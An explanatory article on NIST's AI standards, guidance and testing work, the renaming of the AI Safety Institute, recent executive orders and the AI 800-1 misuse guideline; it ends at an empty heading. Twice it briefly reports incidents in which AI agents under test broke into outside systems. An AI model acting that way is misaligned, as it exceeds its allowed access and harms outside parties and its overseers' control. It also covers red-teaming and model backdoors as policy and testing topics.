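# AI standards, security guidance and testing at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)

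## How NIST and the United States make technical standards

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the national measurement laboratory of the United States and an agency of the Department of Commerce. It dates from 1901, according to StandardsPortal, a guide to the US standards system. Its staff study how to measure things reliably, from the properties of building materials to the security of computer networks, and help industry and government agree on common methods. In artificial intelligence (AI), NIST researches how to test systems, publishes advice on securing them, tests particular models, and contributes to the standards that private bodies write.

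Two parts of NIST do most of the AI work. The Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) handles general AI measurement, cybersecurity guidance and standards. A separate centre tests the most advanced models. It began as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed CAISI in June 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026. Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, federal bodies have used the term "super intelligence" (SI) for AI, and NIST has retitled its AI landing page, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*.

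NIST is not a regulator, so it cannot order a company to test a model, fine it for a bad result or keep a product off the market. According to StandardsPortal, NIST guides other federal agencies in their standards work but does not control that work. A NIST document is therefore binding only when someone else, such as a legislature, a regulator or a customer writing a contract, requires people to follow it.

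### Measurement, guideline, standard, regulation

Suppose engineers plant malicious instructions in emails and find that an AI assistant obeys them in 12 percent of trials. That figure is a measurement, produced by a particular method and subject to some uncertainty. Whether 12 percent is acceptable is a separate judgment. If NIST then publishes advice on how to run such trials, the advice is a guideline. NIST issues guidelines in its own name and does not need anyone else to agree, though it usually asks for comments first.

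NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a set of ITL slides from March 2026, uses the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The recognised body is usually a private standards developing organization (SDO), in which companies, academics, officials and others draft and approve texts. The busiest for AI is SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Despite its name, NIST writes few standards in this sense. It issues Federal Information Processing Standards for the government's own computer systems, but its AI documents are nearly all guidelines or research reports.

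A regulation can have the same wording as a standard but differs in its force. The World Trade Organization (WTO) defines a technical regulation as a document on product characteristics, or on related production methods, with which compliance is mandatory. If a regulator barred hospitals from buying any assistant that fails the email test, the test method would become part of a regulation, no matter who first wrote it.

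Other parts of government can make NIST's guidelines mandatory in the same way, and can later drop the requirement. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, told agencies to obtain a statement from software producers that they complied with SP 800-218, NIST's advice on secure software development. The requirement covered new software and major version changes, according to Mondaq's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach*. OMB withdrew it on 23 January 2026, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) reports.

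NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI 100-1) in January 2023, after Congress ordered it to write one. The framework is voluntary advice to organisations on identifying, measuring and managing the risks of the AI systems they build or use. A revised version was still to come when NIST (2026) listed its plans in March 2026. A bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require federal agencies to use the framework.

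### The 1995 Act and Circular A-119

Congress wrote the American preference for privately written standards into law in section 12(d) of the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, which President Clinton signed in March 1996, according to NIST's *NTTAA Reports* (2021). Federal agencies must use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies. They must also consult those bodies, and must take part in their work when this serves the public interest and fits the agency's mission and budget. An agency may use other standards if a consensus standard would conflict with the law or be "otherwise impractical", but its head must then send OMB an explanation.

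The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016) contains the working instructions. The policy is older than the Act, which made existing practice law, but the current text took effect in January 2016. It is still in use. The Department of Energy's *OMB A119 Federal Participation Activities* (2026), for example, offers templates for the annual reports that OMB expects.

OMB defines a voluntary consensus body by its procedures. The process must be open, so that interested parties have a meaningful chance to participate without discrimination. It must be balanced, with a broad range of parties and "no single interest dominating the decision-making". Due process requires published rules, adequate notice, time to review drafts, access to other participants' objections and a fair way to resolve conflicts. The body must have an impartial appeals process for procedural complaints.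 Consensus means general agreement but not necessarily unanimity, so the body can approve a standard over a minority's objections if it has considered them fairly. If a standard includes patented technology, OMB also expects the body to have a policy under which the patent owners license it on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

An agency that wants a test method for AI systems it intends to buy first looks for a suitable consensus standard and uses one if it exists. If a consensus body is likely to publish one in time, the agency should join the drafting, or at least follow it, instead of writing its own. Otherwise, the agency may use another industry standard, ask an SDO to start work, or write a "government-unique" standard. It must explain its choice only if it uses a government-unique standard in place of an available consensus one. Agencies send these explanations to NIST by 31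 December each year, and NIST publishes them and passes them to OMB.

The duty is weaker than the wording of the Act suggests. OMB counts a standard as impractical if it would be inadequate, inefficient or less useful than another, and it leaves regulators free to decide how much risk is acceptable. An agency with a good reason not to use a standard mainly faces extra paperwork.

Federal employees may vote in standards bodies and chair their committees. OMB adds that taking part does not amount to endorsing the resulting standard, so a standard whose editor is a NIST scientist is still the standards body's own.

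### NIST as convener, and its duties on AI

NIST chairs the Interagency Committee on Standards Policy, where agencies coordinate their positions. The committee has a working group on AI. NIST's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) describes the agency's role as "federal AI standards coordinator". NIST gathers opinions from companies, researchers and other agencies, forms a view and argues for it inside standards development organizations (SDOs). It also does the research needed before a standard can be written, and produces tools that help people apply the standard afterwards. NIST has recently begun to prepare "zero drafts", which are full preliminary texts that it writes with outside help and offers to an SDO as a starting point.

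As a convener, NIST helps decide what to standardise. Its Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) considers standards urgent and feasible now for terminology, testing methods and metrics, security, privacy, and transparency between the firms in an AI supply chain. In its view, energy use, test datasets and conformity assessment (ways of demonstrating that a product meets a standard) need more scientific work first. Explainability and interpretability, which concern why a system produced a given output, need significant foundational research.

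Congress gave NIST specific AI duties in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. These duties are now in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code. NIST "shall" support technical standards and guidelines for trustworthy AI, including ones for detecting bias in training data and applications. It "shall" also take part in developing AI standards, with the aim that they reflect the state of the technology and come from processes open to all. Congress gave NIST two years to produce a voluntary risk management framework, and one year each for guidance on sharing data and best practices for documenting datasets. The framework may not require anyone to use particular technology products. NIST "may", but does not have to, produce research datasets and set up testbeds for finding weaknesses in AI systems. Congress added the testbed power in 2022.

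Congress authorised $64 million for this work in fiscal year 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025, but the section specifies no amount for later years. An authorisation only permits funding, and Congress has to appropriate the money separately.

Presidents also assign tasks to NIST and withdraw them. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* lists orders from 2019 onwards. One, issued in October 2023, directed NIST to write a long list of guidelines and was revoked on 20 January 2025. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then assigned new tasks. NIST's statutory duties did not change during this period.

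### The arguments over private-sector standards

The usual defence of the American model is that people who build a technology understand it better than officials do. The Office of Management and Budget lists reliance on private expertise among the goals of its policy, along with saving the government the cost of writing standards itself. The gap in knowledge is especially wide for advanced AI, because the developers hold the models and most of the internal test results. But the people who know most would also bear the greatest burden from a demanding standard. That seems a good reason for the government to keep a laboratory that can run its own tests, so that its delegates don't have to rely only on what the companies tell them.

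OMB describes a government-unique standard as one that the private sector does not generally use unless a regulation, purchase or programme requires it. Companies are more likely to adopt a standard they helped to write, and in a field with few binding rules, voluntary use may be all the use a standard gets. Wide use shows that firms find a standard acceptable, but not that it is good, since it may require very little of them.

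The trade argument rests on the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which requires governments that regulate products to base their rules on relevant international standards where these exist, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. A company whose methods become the international standard can therefore hope to sell in many countries without redesigning its product for each. This may help AI companies less than advocates tend to assume, because the agreement does not cover services and companies sell a great deal of AI as an online service.

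Critics complain most often that the process is slow. According to ITL's slides, people in the field keep asking for some AI standards as soon as possible and for a much wider range of people to help write them. These demands conflict, since every new participant brings objections that the committee must hear. NIST responds by publishing guidelines while the committees work and by using zero drafts to move some of the consultation to before the formal process begins. Delay can also be sensible, because a standard for explaining AI decisions written today might lock in methods that researchers will soon abandon. This reason for delay does not apply to terminology and test methods, which ITL ranks as ready.

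Taking part in standards development takes time and money. OMB acknowledges that fees and modes of participation can keep out small firms, public interest groups and the general public, and asks agencies to consider such barriers when they choose a standard. People may also have to pay to read a standard, because SDOs hold copyright in their texts. OMB encourages free read-only access while a rule is open for comment, but an agency may adopt a standard without it. NIST's guidelines partly remedy these problems, because anybody may comment on a public draft and, according to NIST's publication policies, its employees' works carry no copyright in the United States. But commenting on a draft doesn't give anyone a vote in an SDO, and a small charity that can write to NIST may still be unable to afford three years of committee meetings.

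Because participation costs money, large firms that can send several experts to every meeting can come to dominate the process. The balance requirement is meant to prevent this, and OMB adds that government participants can help provide balance. This protection is limited because OMB's instructions bind federal agencies, not the SDOs. An SDO that lets one industry run its committees risks little more than losing the government's preference for its standards, and only if someone at an agency notices.

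The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) instead criticizes what happens after the standards are written. It argues that voluntary rules were meant to be temporary, and that treating them as permanent leads to years of commitments without enforceable accountability. Defenders of the model can correctly reply that nothing in the Act or the Circular stops Congress or a regulator from making a standard compulsory. The problem therefore lies outside NIST. The model produces texts that are fit to be made law, but someone with legal authority still has to act on them.

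### Reading a NIST document number

NIST publications carry numbers that show their series, version and status. NIST (2021) proposed the present scheme because most of its publications had no identifier that distinguished one version from another, and it has used a common format since April 2022. For example, Witte's *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (2026) is numbered NIST SP 800-221r1 ipd, which means that it is a Special Publication (SP) in the 800 subseries, document 221, first revision (r1), initial public draft (ipd). Similarly, SP 800-57pt1r6 ipd, listed in NIST's *Current Drafts* (2026), is the initial public draft of the sixth revision of part 1 of SP 800-57.

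The codes for drafts, which the software documentation site RubyDoc.info spells out, apply only to documents that are not final.

| Marking | Meaning | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| ipd | Initial public draft | Open to change; cite it as a draft |
| 2pd, 3pd and so on | Second or later public draft | A further draft, still not NIST's settled advice |
| fpd | Final public draft | Still a draft, in spite of the name |
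| No draft code | Final publication | Current unless NIST has since revised or withdrawn it |
| r1, r2 and so on | Revision | If a draft code follows, the previous final version remains current |
| Withdrawn | NIST no longer maintains the document, often because a newer one replaces it | Look for the replacement, and check whether a contract names the old version |

NIST can change a document's substance in a revision, but an errata update can only correct or clarify a final text without changing its technical content. Each version keeps its own permanent link, so an old link to a draft still leads to that draft. PDFs issued since August 2022 may have a button that shows the document's current status. The button is useful because people often leave out the draft code when they mention a document. NIST's March 2026 overview omitted the code from "NIST AI 800-2", which was then out for comment.

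A document's series roughly indicates what kind of document it is. In NIST's list of March 2025, AI 100 is for reports, including the Risk Management Framework, and AI 800 is for the AI Safety Institute's work on measuring the risks of advanced AI. CAISI later used AI 800 for its guidance on automated tests, statistical models and monitoring after release. SP 800 is much older and covers computer security generally, according to NIST's *Reports by Series*. It also includes AI documents about security, such as Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), SP 800-239 ipd, on which NIST took comments until 25 September 2026. The SP 2400 series is newer than the list. It includes SP 2400-801, the draft on which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is based. That document is CAISSI's request of 24 November 2026 for comments on how to measure how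 much AI helps people perform a task.

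## How the AI Safety Institute became CAISI and then CAISSI

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in 2023, according to the news site ExecutiveGov. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new list of duties. In autumn 2026, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

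A few days before the first name change, officials were still considering a name that included "safety". Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft press release that left the Institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. Lutnick's eventual announcement sounded like a sharper break. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This overstated the Institute's power, since it could not limit anyone. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the core mission continuing under a new name.

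### The two mandates compared

President Biden set out the Institute's testing duties in his October 2024 *National Security Memorandum on AI*, which is reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The innovation-policy organisation SSTI reprinted the Commerce Department's list of duties for CAISI.

| Duty | AI Safety Institute, October 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
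| Contact with industry | Main federal contact for developers on voluntary testing | Main federal contact for industry on testing and joint research | Kept |
| Agreements | Voluntary testing before and after a model's release | Voluntary agreements with developers and outside evaluators | Kept |
| Dangerous capabilities | Unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for "system autonomy" | Unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cyber, biological and chemical ones | Kept, without autonomy |
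| Civil rights | Tests to cover privacy, discrimination and free expression where appropriate | No mention | Dropped |
| Guidance | Safety, security and trustworthiness | Security | Narrowed |
| Foreign models | No separate duty | Assess rivals' models, their spread and their possible backdoors | Added |
| Foreign regulation | No duty to oppose it | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" rules on American technology | Added |
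| International standards | No aim of dominance | "Ensure U.S. dominance" | Added |

CAISI kept the duties that matter most to developers. Companies could still volunteer models for testing, and CAISI would still check whether those models could help someone carry out cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Frontier AI National Security Testing Agreements* (2026), CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier ones.

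"System autonomy" refers to what a model can do without human direction, including things its operators did not intend. The 2025 list omits it, but this may matter less than it seems because the words "such as" leave the list open. The word "demonstrable" favours risks that a tester can show today over ones that researchers expect later. The centre has still addressed the subject. NIST recently announced a CAISSI document on preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems.

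Commerce set out two separate duties on foreign models. One is to compare the capabilities of American and adversary systems and track how widely foreign ones are adopted. The other is to look for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence", including backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system or hidden triggers for bad behaviour. The duties require different kinds of work, because how a model's capabilities compare with those of its American rivals does not show whether it is safe to install.

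CAISI has continued to cooperate with other governments since taking on its new international duties. It has run a joint study with the UK's AI Security Institute, and an international network of government testing bodies has published a list of key practices for evaluations. The Institute's international work was mainly about shared methods for testing safety, but Commerce's stated aim is now for American officials to resist foreign rules they consider excessive.

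### The Action Plan's tasks

The White House gave NIST a much longer list of tasks in July 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), NIST is to revise its AI Risk Management Framework and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. This is the plan's most direct instruction about the wording of a NIST document. It concerns social harms, as did the civil rights testing that Commerce left out of CAISI's mandate in June.

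Most of the other tasks extend work that NIST already did:

- With CAISI, it is to publish guidelines that help federal agencies evaluate AI systems for themselves, and to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods.
- It is to convene people from fields such as health care, energy and agriculture to speed up national standards for AI, and to measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks.
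- It is to work with industry so that the teams who respond to cyberattacks are also ready for failures of AI systems.
- With the defence and intelligence agencies, it is to help create technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

Under the plan, CAISI is to evaluate advanced models for national security risks and study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*, an unofficial reference page, counts 17 tasks for the centre in all. The plan calls these tasks "recommended policy actions". A president can expect an agency to carry them out, but they do not add to the agency's legal powers.

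### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. An agent is an AI system that takes actions for its user, such as sending messages, running code or buying things. NIST wants agents that people can adopt with confidence, that act securely for their users, and that work with one another's systems.

When a traveller's AI agent books a flight, the airline needs to know that the agent acts for that customer, what it may spend, and whom to hold responsible if it buys the wrong ticket. A common method for answering these questions would save the airline from building a separate connection for each AI company, but if that method is weak, a thief can exploit it everywhere. Agents therefore need standards for both interoperability and security, and improving one can weaken the other.

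The initiative has three parts. In the first, NIST supports industry in developing agent standards and promotes American leadership in the international bodies that approve them. The second supports open-source protocols, which are freely available rules for how agents exchange information with each other and other software. The third is research on agent security and identity. CAISI had already asked the public how to secure agents, and ITL had issued a concept paper on how to identify them and control what they are allowed to do.

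NIST is leaving agent standards to the standards bodies, which have a backlog. In GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*, Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards policy, said that most organisations still use older predictive systems, such as software that scores loan applications. He said the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to evaluate those systems before agents arrived. Work on agents could easily draw experts away from finishing those evaluation methods.

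### The NIST AI Consortium

NIST created the AI Safety Institute Consortium in 2024 so that companies, universities and other organisations could contribute to measurement methods for AI safety. Longterm Wiki reports that the consortium has more than 280 member organisations and survived the 2025 reorganisation. In May 2026, NIST turned it into the NIST AI Consortium, which the trade publication FedScoop called the first news of the consortium in some time.

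NIST says the new consortium focuses on AI innovation and adoption. The consortium's six task groups each cover a different aspect of measurement science and evaluation. This change in emphasis resembles CAISI's, but much of the technical work could stay the same. For example, a hospital deciding whether to adopt a diagnostic tool and a researcher worried about the tool's errors both need to know how often it is wrong.

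The consortium is not a standards development organization, so its members can help design and try out a test but cannot approve it as a standard.

### Executive Order 14409 and the National Security Agency

On 2 June 2026 President Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, the leading role in testing the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. His Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring these capabilities. They must also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

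The three agencies must consult several officials about this process, including NIST's director. The NSA's director then consults another list of officials, which does not include NIST, and decides whether a particular model is over the threshold. The order does not mention CAISI.

The procedure is voluntary for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model it is developing qualifies. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The company and the government then choose those partners together to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the 30 days as pre-publication access, down from 90 in an earlier draft. But the period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well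 before the public does. Trump also specified that this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit.

Biden's memorandum had already told the NSA to build up classified testing of models' cyber capabilities, while the AI Safety Institute led the unclassified testing. CAISI's 2025 mandate is also for unclassified evaluations, so the NSA did not simply take over its work. The change is that a classified test now decides which models belong to an official category, so on cyber capabilities the NSA's result counts for more than NIST's.

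There is a good case for keeping the tests secret, because a public test of how well a model attacks real networks could help attackers, and developers could train their models on the questions. But outsiders cannot check or repeat a classified method, and a standards organization cannot turn it into an open standard. ANSI coordinates the private American standards system, and its *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) singled out the benchmarking process as the part of the order most relevant to the standards community. That community will have to depend on methods that NIST and others can publish.

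Trump also gave NIST no part in a clearinghouse that he told the Treasury to form with the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse is meant to find software vulnerabilities with AI and coordinate the repairs. NIST has maintained the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of such flaws, since 2005. FedScoop reported that the Commerce Department's inspector general had recently found that NIST mismanaged the database.

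### "Super intelligence" and the new name

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order telling US agencies to call AI "super intelligence" (SI). He had earlier argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents but exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. NIST applied the order to its main AI page the next day, and has also applied it to the centre's name.

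Stanciuc explains that the federal term "superintelligence" (SI) covers whatever US law already defines as AI, including ordinary systems that make predictions or recommendations. A CAISSI guideline on "SI systems" may therefore apply to a simple chatbot, even though many people use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. The definition could still change, because Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new one for Congress.

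NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six duties the centre had in June 2025, almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other difference is that CAISSI is to work on standards with "NIST staff", where Commerce had named ITL. This loosens the formal tie between the two offices, though nothing suggests that ITL has lost its standards work. Searching under both names and both terms will find more of the centre's publications, since the older documents keep their titles.

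### The White House accord

Also on 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It followed several incidents in which AI agents under test had broken into outside systems. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

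None of these terms gives CAISSI or NIST a role. The external evaluator's role comes closest, and a company might ask the centre to help with it. But the evaluator has to judge whether the company's controls work, which is a broader audit than testing what a model can do.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. Six companies agreeing among themselves do not meet the openness and balance requirements for a voluntary consensus body, so federal agencies would not have to prefer the resulting standards. Those standards could still become the working ones for the most advanced models, since several of the leading American developers would be following them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as formal self-regulation.

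Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy and dealings with industry, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). CAISSI is supposed to be industry's primary government contact for testing and research, so companies may now have two federal bodies to approach.

### Which office to approach

In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) said CAISI was concerned with the adoption and secure deployment of American AI, its protection from adversaries, and competition with China. It said ITL was concerned with better ways to measure whether AI systems are trustworthy, and with resources that help others measure this. Both offices work on agents and evaluation methods, so it helps to check which one issued a document on either topic.

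| If you want to | Approach |
|---|---|
| Have an advanced commercial model tested | CAISSI, through a voluntary agreement |
| Comment on guidance for testing advanced models or measuring uplift (how much AI improves people's performance) | CAISSI |
| Use or comment on the AI Risk Management Framework or most of NIST's cybersecurity guidelines | ITL |
| Contribute to a zero draft or ask about NIST's work in SDOs | ITL |
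| Raise a question about AI agents | CAISSI for security testing, ITL for identity and authorisation |
| Join research on measurement methods | NIST AI Consortium |
| Test a system on data withheld from developers | NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division |
| Use AI to raise productivity in manufacturing | The centre that NIST supports with MITRE, a non-profit research organisation |
| Find out whether a model is a "covered frontier model" | The voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409; the NSA's director decides |

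CAISI signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to support evaluations for USAi, a platform that offers AI tools to federal agencies.

### The effect on NIST's part in standards

The reorganisation changed the purpose of NIST's standards work more than its scope. NIST took on AI agents as a new field and received a more explicit instruction to help industry write standards, but it gained no power to impose them, and its statutory duties stayed the same. In a strategy presentation of March 2026, NIST made American leadership in standards an agency-wide goal and tied it to promoting US trade.

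"Dominance" is an awkward aim for an agency that works through consensus bodies, which must not let any single interest dominate. The aim can be compatible with consensus if it means that American experts bring the best-prepared proposals and other countries accept them on their merits. But CAISSI's stated duties include opposing foreign regulation, which gives delegates from those countries some reason to examine its proposals more closely.

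NIST's position in testing has weakened. The NSA now makes the most consequential federal judgment about a model's cyber capabilities, and the companies have promised to write safety standards but have not given NIST a role in writing them. NIST's best remaining source of influence is that it can publish its methods. A committee can examine, repeat and adopt a published test, which it cannot do with a classified benchmark and may not be able to do with a company's internal audit.

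## Which Executive Order 14110 documents still stand

President Biden requested several of NIST's best-known AI documents in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 but did not withdraw the documents. By then, four of them were final, and NIST had also released a piece of testing software. A guideline on the misuse of advanced models was still a draft, and NIST had apparently not finished it by March 2026.

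### The tasks and deadlines

Most of NIST's work came from section 4.1 of the order, whose official text is in the Federal Register (2023). NIST had 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to:

- write a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content
- write a companion to its secure software development framework for the same systems and for "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks
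- start work on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, especially harmful ones
- set guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and for managing the risks of dual-use foundation models
- help provide test environments, together with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation.

Biden addressed sections 4.5 and 11 of the order (full text in AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) to the Commerce Secretary, but NIST (2023) listed both among its own assignments in its December 2023 request for public advice. Section 4.5 required a report within 240 days (by 26 June 2024) on authenticating, labelling and detecting AI-generated content, and guidance on the same subject 180 days after the report. Section 11 required a plan within 270 days for promoting AI standards abroad,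 and a report to the President on the plan's priority actions 180 days later.

The misuse guideline would have mattered more than most NIST advice because section 4.2 of the order required the Commerce Secretary to make developers of the largest models report the results of red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". Until the Secretary set other criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies did not have to pass the tests, but NIST's guidance would have shaped what they had to report. Until that guidance existed, they had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence operations and self-replication.

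### What Trump's two orders did

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked Biden's AI order along with 77 other orders and memoranda. It also required the directors of two White House councils to review what agencies had done under the revoked documents and to "rescind, replace, or amend such actions as appropriate".

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which set up a separate review for AI. Three presidential advisers had to look for actions taken under Executive Order 14110 that conflicted with a new policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where appropriate and lawful. Trump also ordered two Office of Management and Budget memoranda to be revised within 60 days, but he didn't name any NIST publication.

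The two orders therefore ended the instructions to NIST and exposed its publications to review, but withdrawing a publication would have taken a further decision. A law firm's note of 22 January, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), left open what would happen to individual projects.

NIST could keep publishing under its statutory duties, but those duties don't protect any particular document from revision or withdrawal. The July 2025 Action Plan, for example, directed NIST to revise the Risk Management Framework. A revision could leave the framework's generative AI companion out of date even if nobody withdraws it.

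### Checking a document's status

The safest way to check whether a document still stands is to open its permanent link, check its number for a draft code, and look for a withdrawal notice or a newer edition. A newer edition may have the same number with a year added.

NIST's pages about the order are a poor guide to which documents still stand. An archived copy of NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has the task list, release dates and links to the documents, but the live page now has only one sentence, which gives the dates of the order and its rescission. Someone who read only the live page might wrongly conclude that the guidance was withdrawn too. Readers might also wrongly think that NIST's tasks under the order are still in force, because the NIST (2023) announcement of them is still online with an update date of 24 August 2026,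 long after they lapsed.

| Product | Subject | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 600-1 | Risks of generative AI | 26 July 2024 | Final |
| SP 800-218A | Secure development of generative AI | 26 July 2024 | Final |
| AI 100-5 | Plan for global work on AI standards | 26 July 2024 | Final |
| AI 100-4 | Labelling and detecting AI-generated content | 20 November 2024 | Final |
| AI 800-1 | Misuse of dual-use foundation models | January 2025 | Second public draft; no final version by March 2026 |
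| Dioptra | Software for testing models against attacks | July 2024 | Released; check for the current version |

The table gives the status of the four final documents as NIST recorded it before emptying its page. In early 2026, an unofficial tracker titled *NIST AI 600-1* listed the document of that name as unchanged. Any of the four could have a newer edition, so it is worth checking a document's permanent link before citing it in a contract.

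### AI 800-1: the practices in order

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the second draft of AI 800-1. It gives voluntary advice, mainly to the companies that first develop a model, on preventing people from deliberately using it to cause serious harm. Such misuse includes building chemical or biological weapons, attacking computer networks and making child sexual abuse images. The draft leaves out accidental harms, so it would not cover the recent incidents in which AI agents under test broke into outside systems on their own.

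The draft has seven objectives, each with suggested practices. Each practice comes with recommendations for carrying it out and a list of records that would show whether the company did so.

| Objective | Practices |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | 1.1 Anticipate the model's capabilities; 1.2 create threat profiles; 1.3 assess the risk of each |
| 2. Plan to manage it | 2.1 Match safeguards to expected capabilities; 2.2 make an organisational plan |
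| 3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary | 3.1 Assess the risk from such access; 3.2 maintain sufficient security |
| 4. Measure misuse risk | 4.1 Test relevant capabilities; 4.2 red-team the safeguards |
| 5. Mitigate risk before deployment | 5.1 Install proportionate safeguards; 5.2 assess the remaining risk; 5.3 choose a suitable way to deploy |
| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | 6.1 Watch for misuse; 6.2 respond to incidents; 6.3 set up reporting channels; 6.4 protect outside safety researchers; 6.5 pay bounties for reported flaws |
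| 7. Disclose risk management practices | 7.1 Publish transparency reports; 7.2 share details of practices; 7.3 report misuse incidents |

Suppose a company plans a model that may be good at finding flaws in software. Before training, it studies similar models already in use and writes a threat profile. The profile might describe a criminal gang that wants to extort money from hospitals, the steps the gang must complete, which of those steps the model could help with, and the likely harm. The company would need a separate profile for a hostile government using the same capability, since the government's aims and resources differ.

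The company then estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, compared with what the gang could already do with existing tools. The Institute calls this difference the marginal risk. It is small if free software already finds the same flaws just as cheaply, and large if the model lets untrained people do the work of experts.

Next, the company decides which safeguards would be enough and what it will do if tests show that they are not. It also considers theft, because someone who steals the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can run the model without the company's monitoring. A company that relies on keeping the model secret should develop it only when the risk of unauthorised access is low enough, and adjust or halt the work if that risk rises.

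Testing starts with quick automated tasks, which may be enough to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the results are worrying or unclear, the company moves to slower and more realistic tests. Testers should try to get the best performance they can from the model, for instance by giving it extra tools or further training, because an attacker would do the same.

The red team should know at least as much about the safeguards as an attacker could, and any substitute task it attempts should be no harder than the real crime. Otherwise, the team's failure would be weak evidence that real attackers would fail too. The Institute also advises allowing for attackers who have more time or skill than the testers.

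The company then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, preferably with a margin of safety for attack methods discovered later. It can release the model in stages, starting with an online service that it can monitor and shut off. Once the public can download the weights, the company can hardly take them back. After release, the company looks for misuse, rehearses its response to serious cases and promises not to sue researchers who report flaws in good faith.

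The order of the steps makes sense because a company that waits until just before launch to consider theft or safeguards has few options left. The guideline's main weakness is that the developer decides when it has managed a risk "adequately". The Institute acknowledged that safeguards are often brittle and that few techniques exist for judging them in real conditions. A company could therefore follow every step and still release a dangerous model.

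### How the second draft differs from the first

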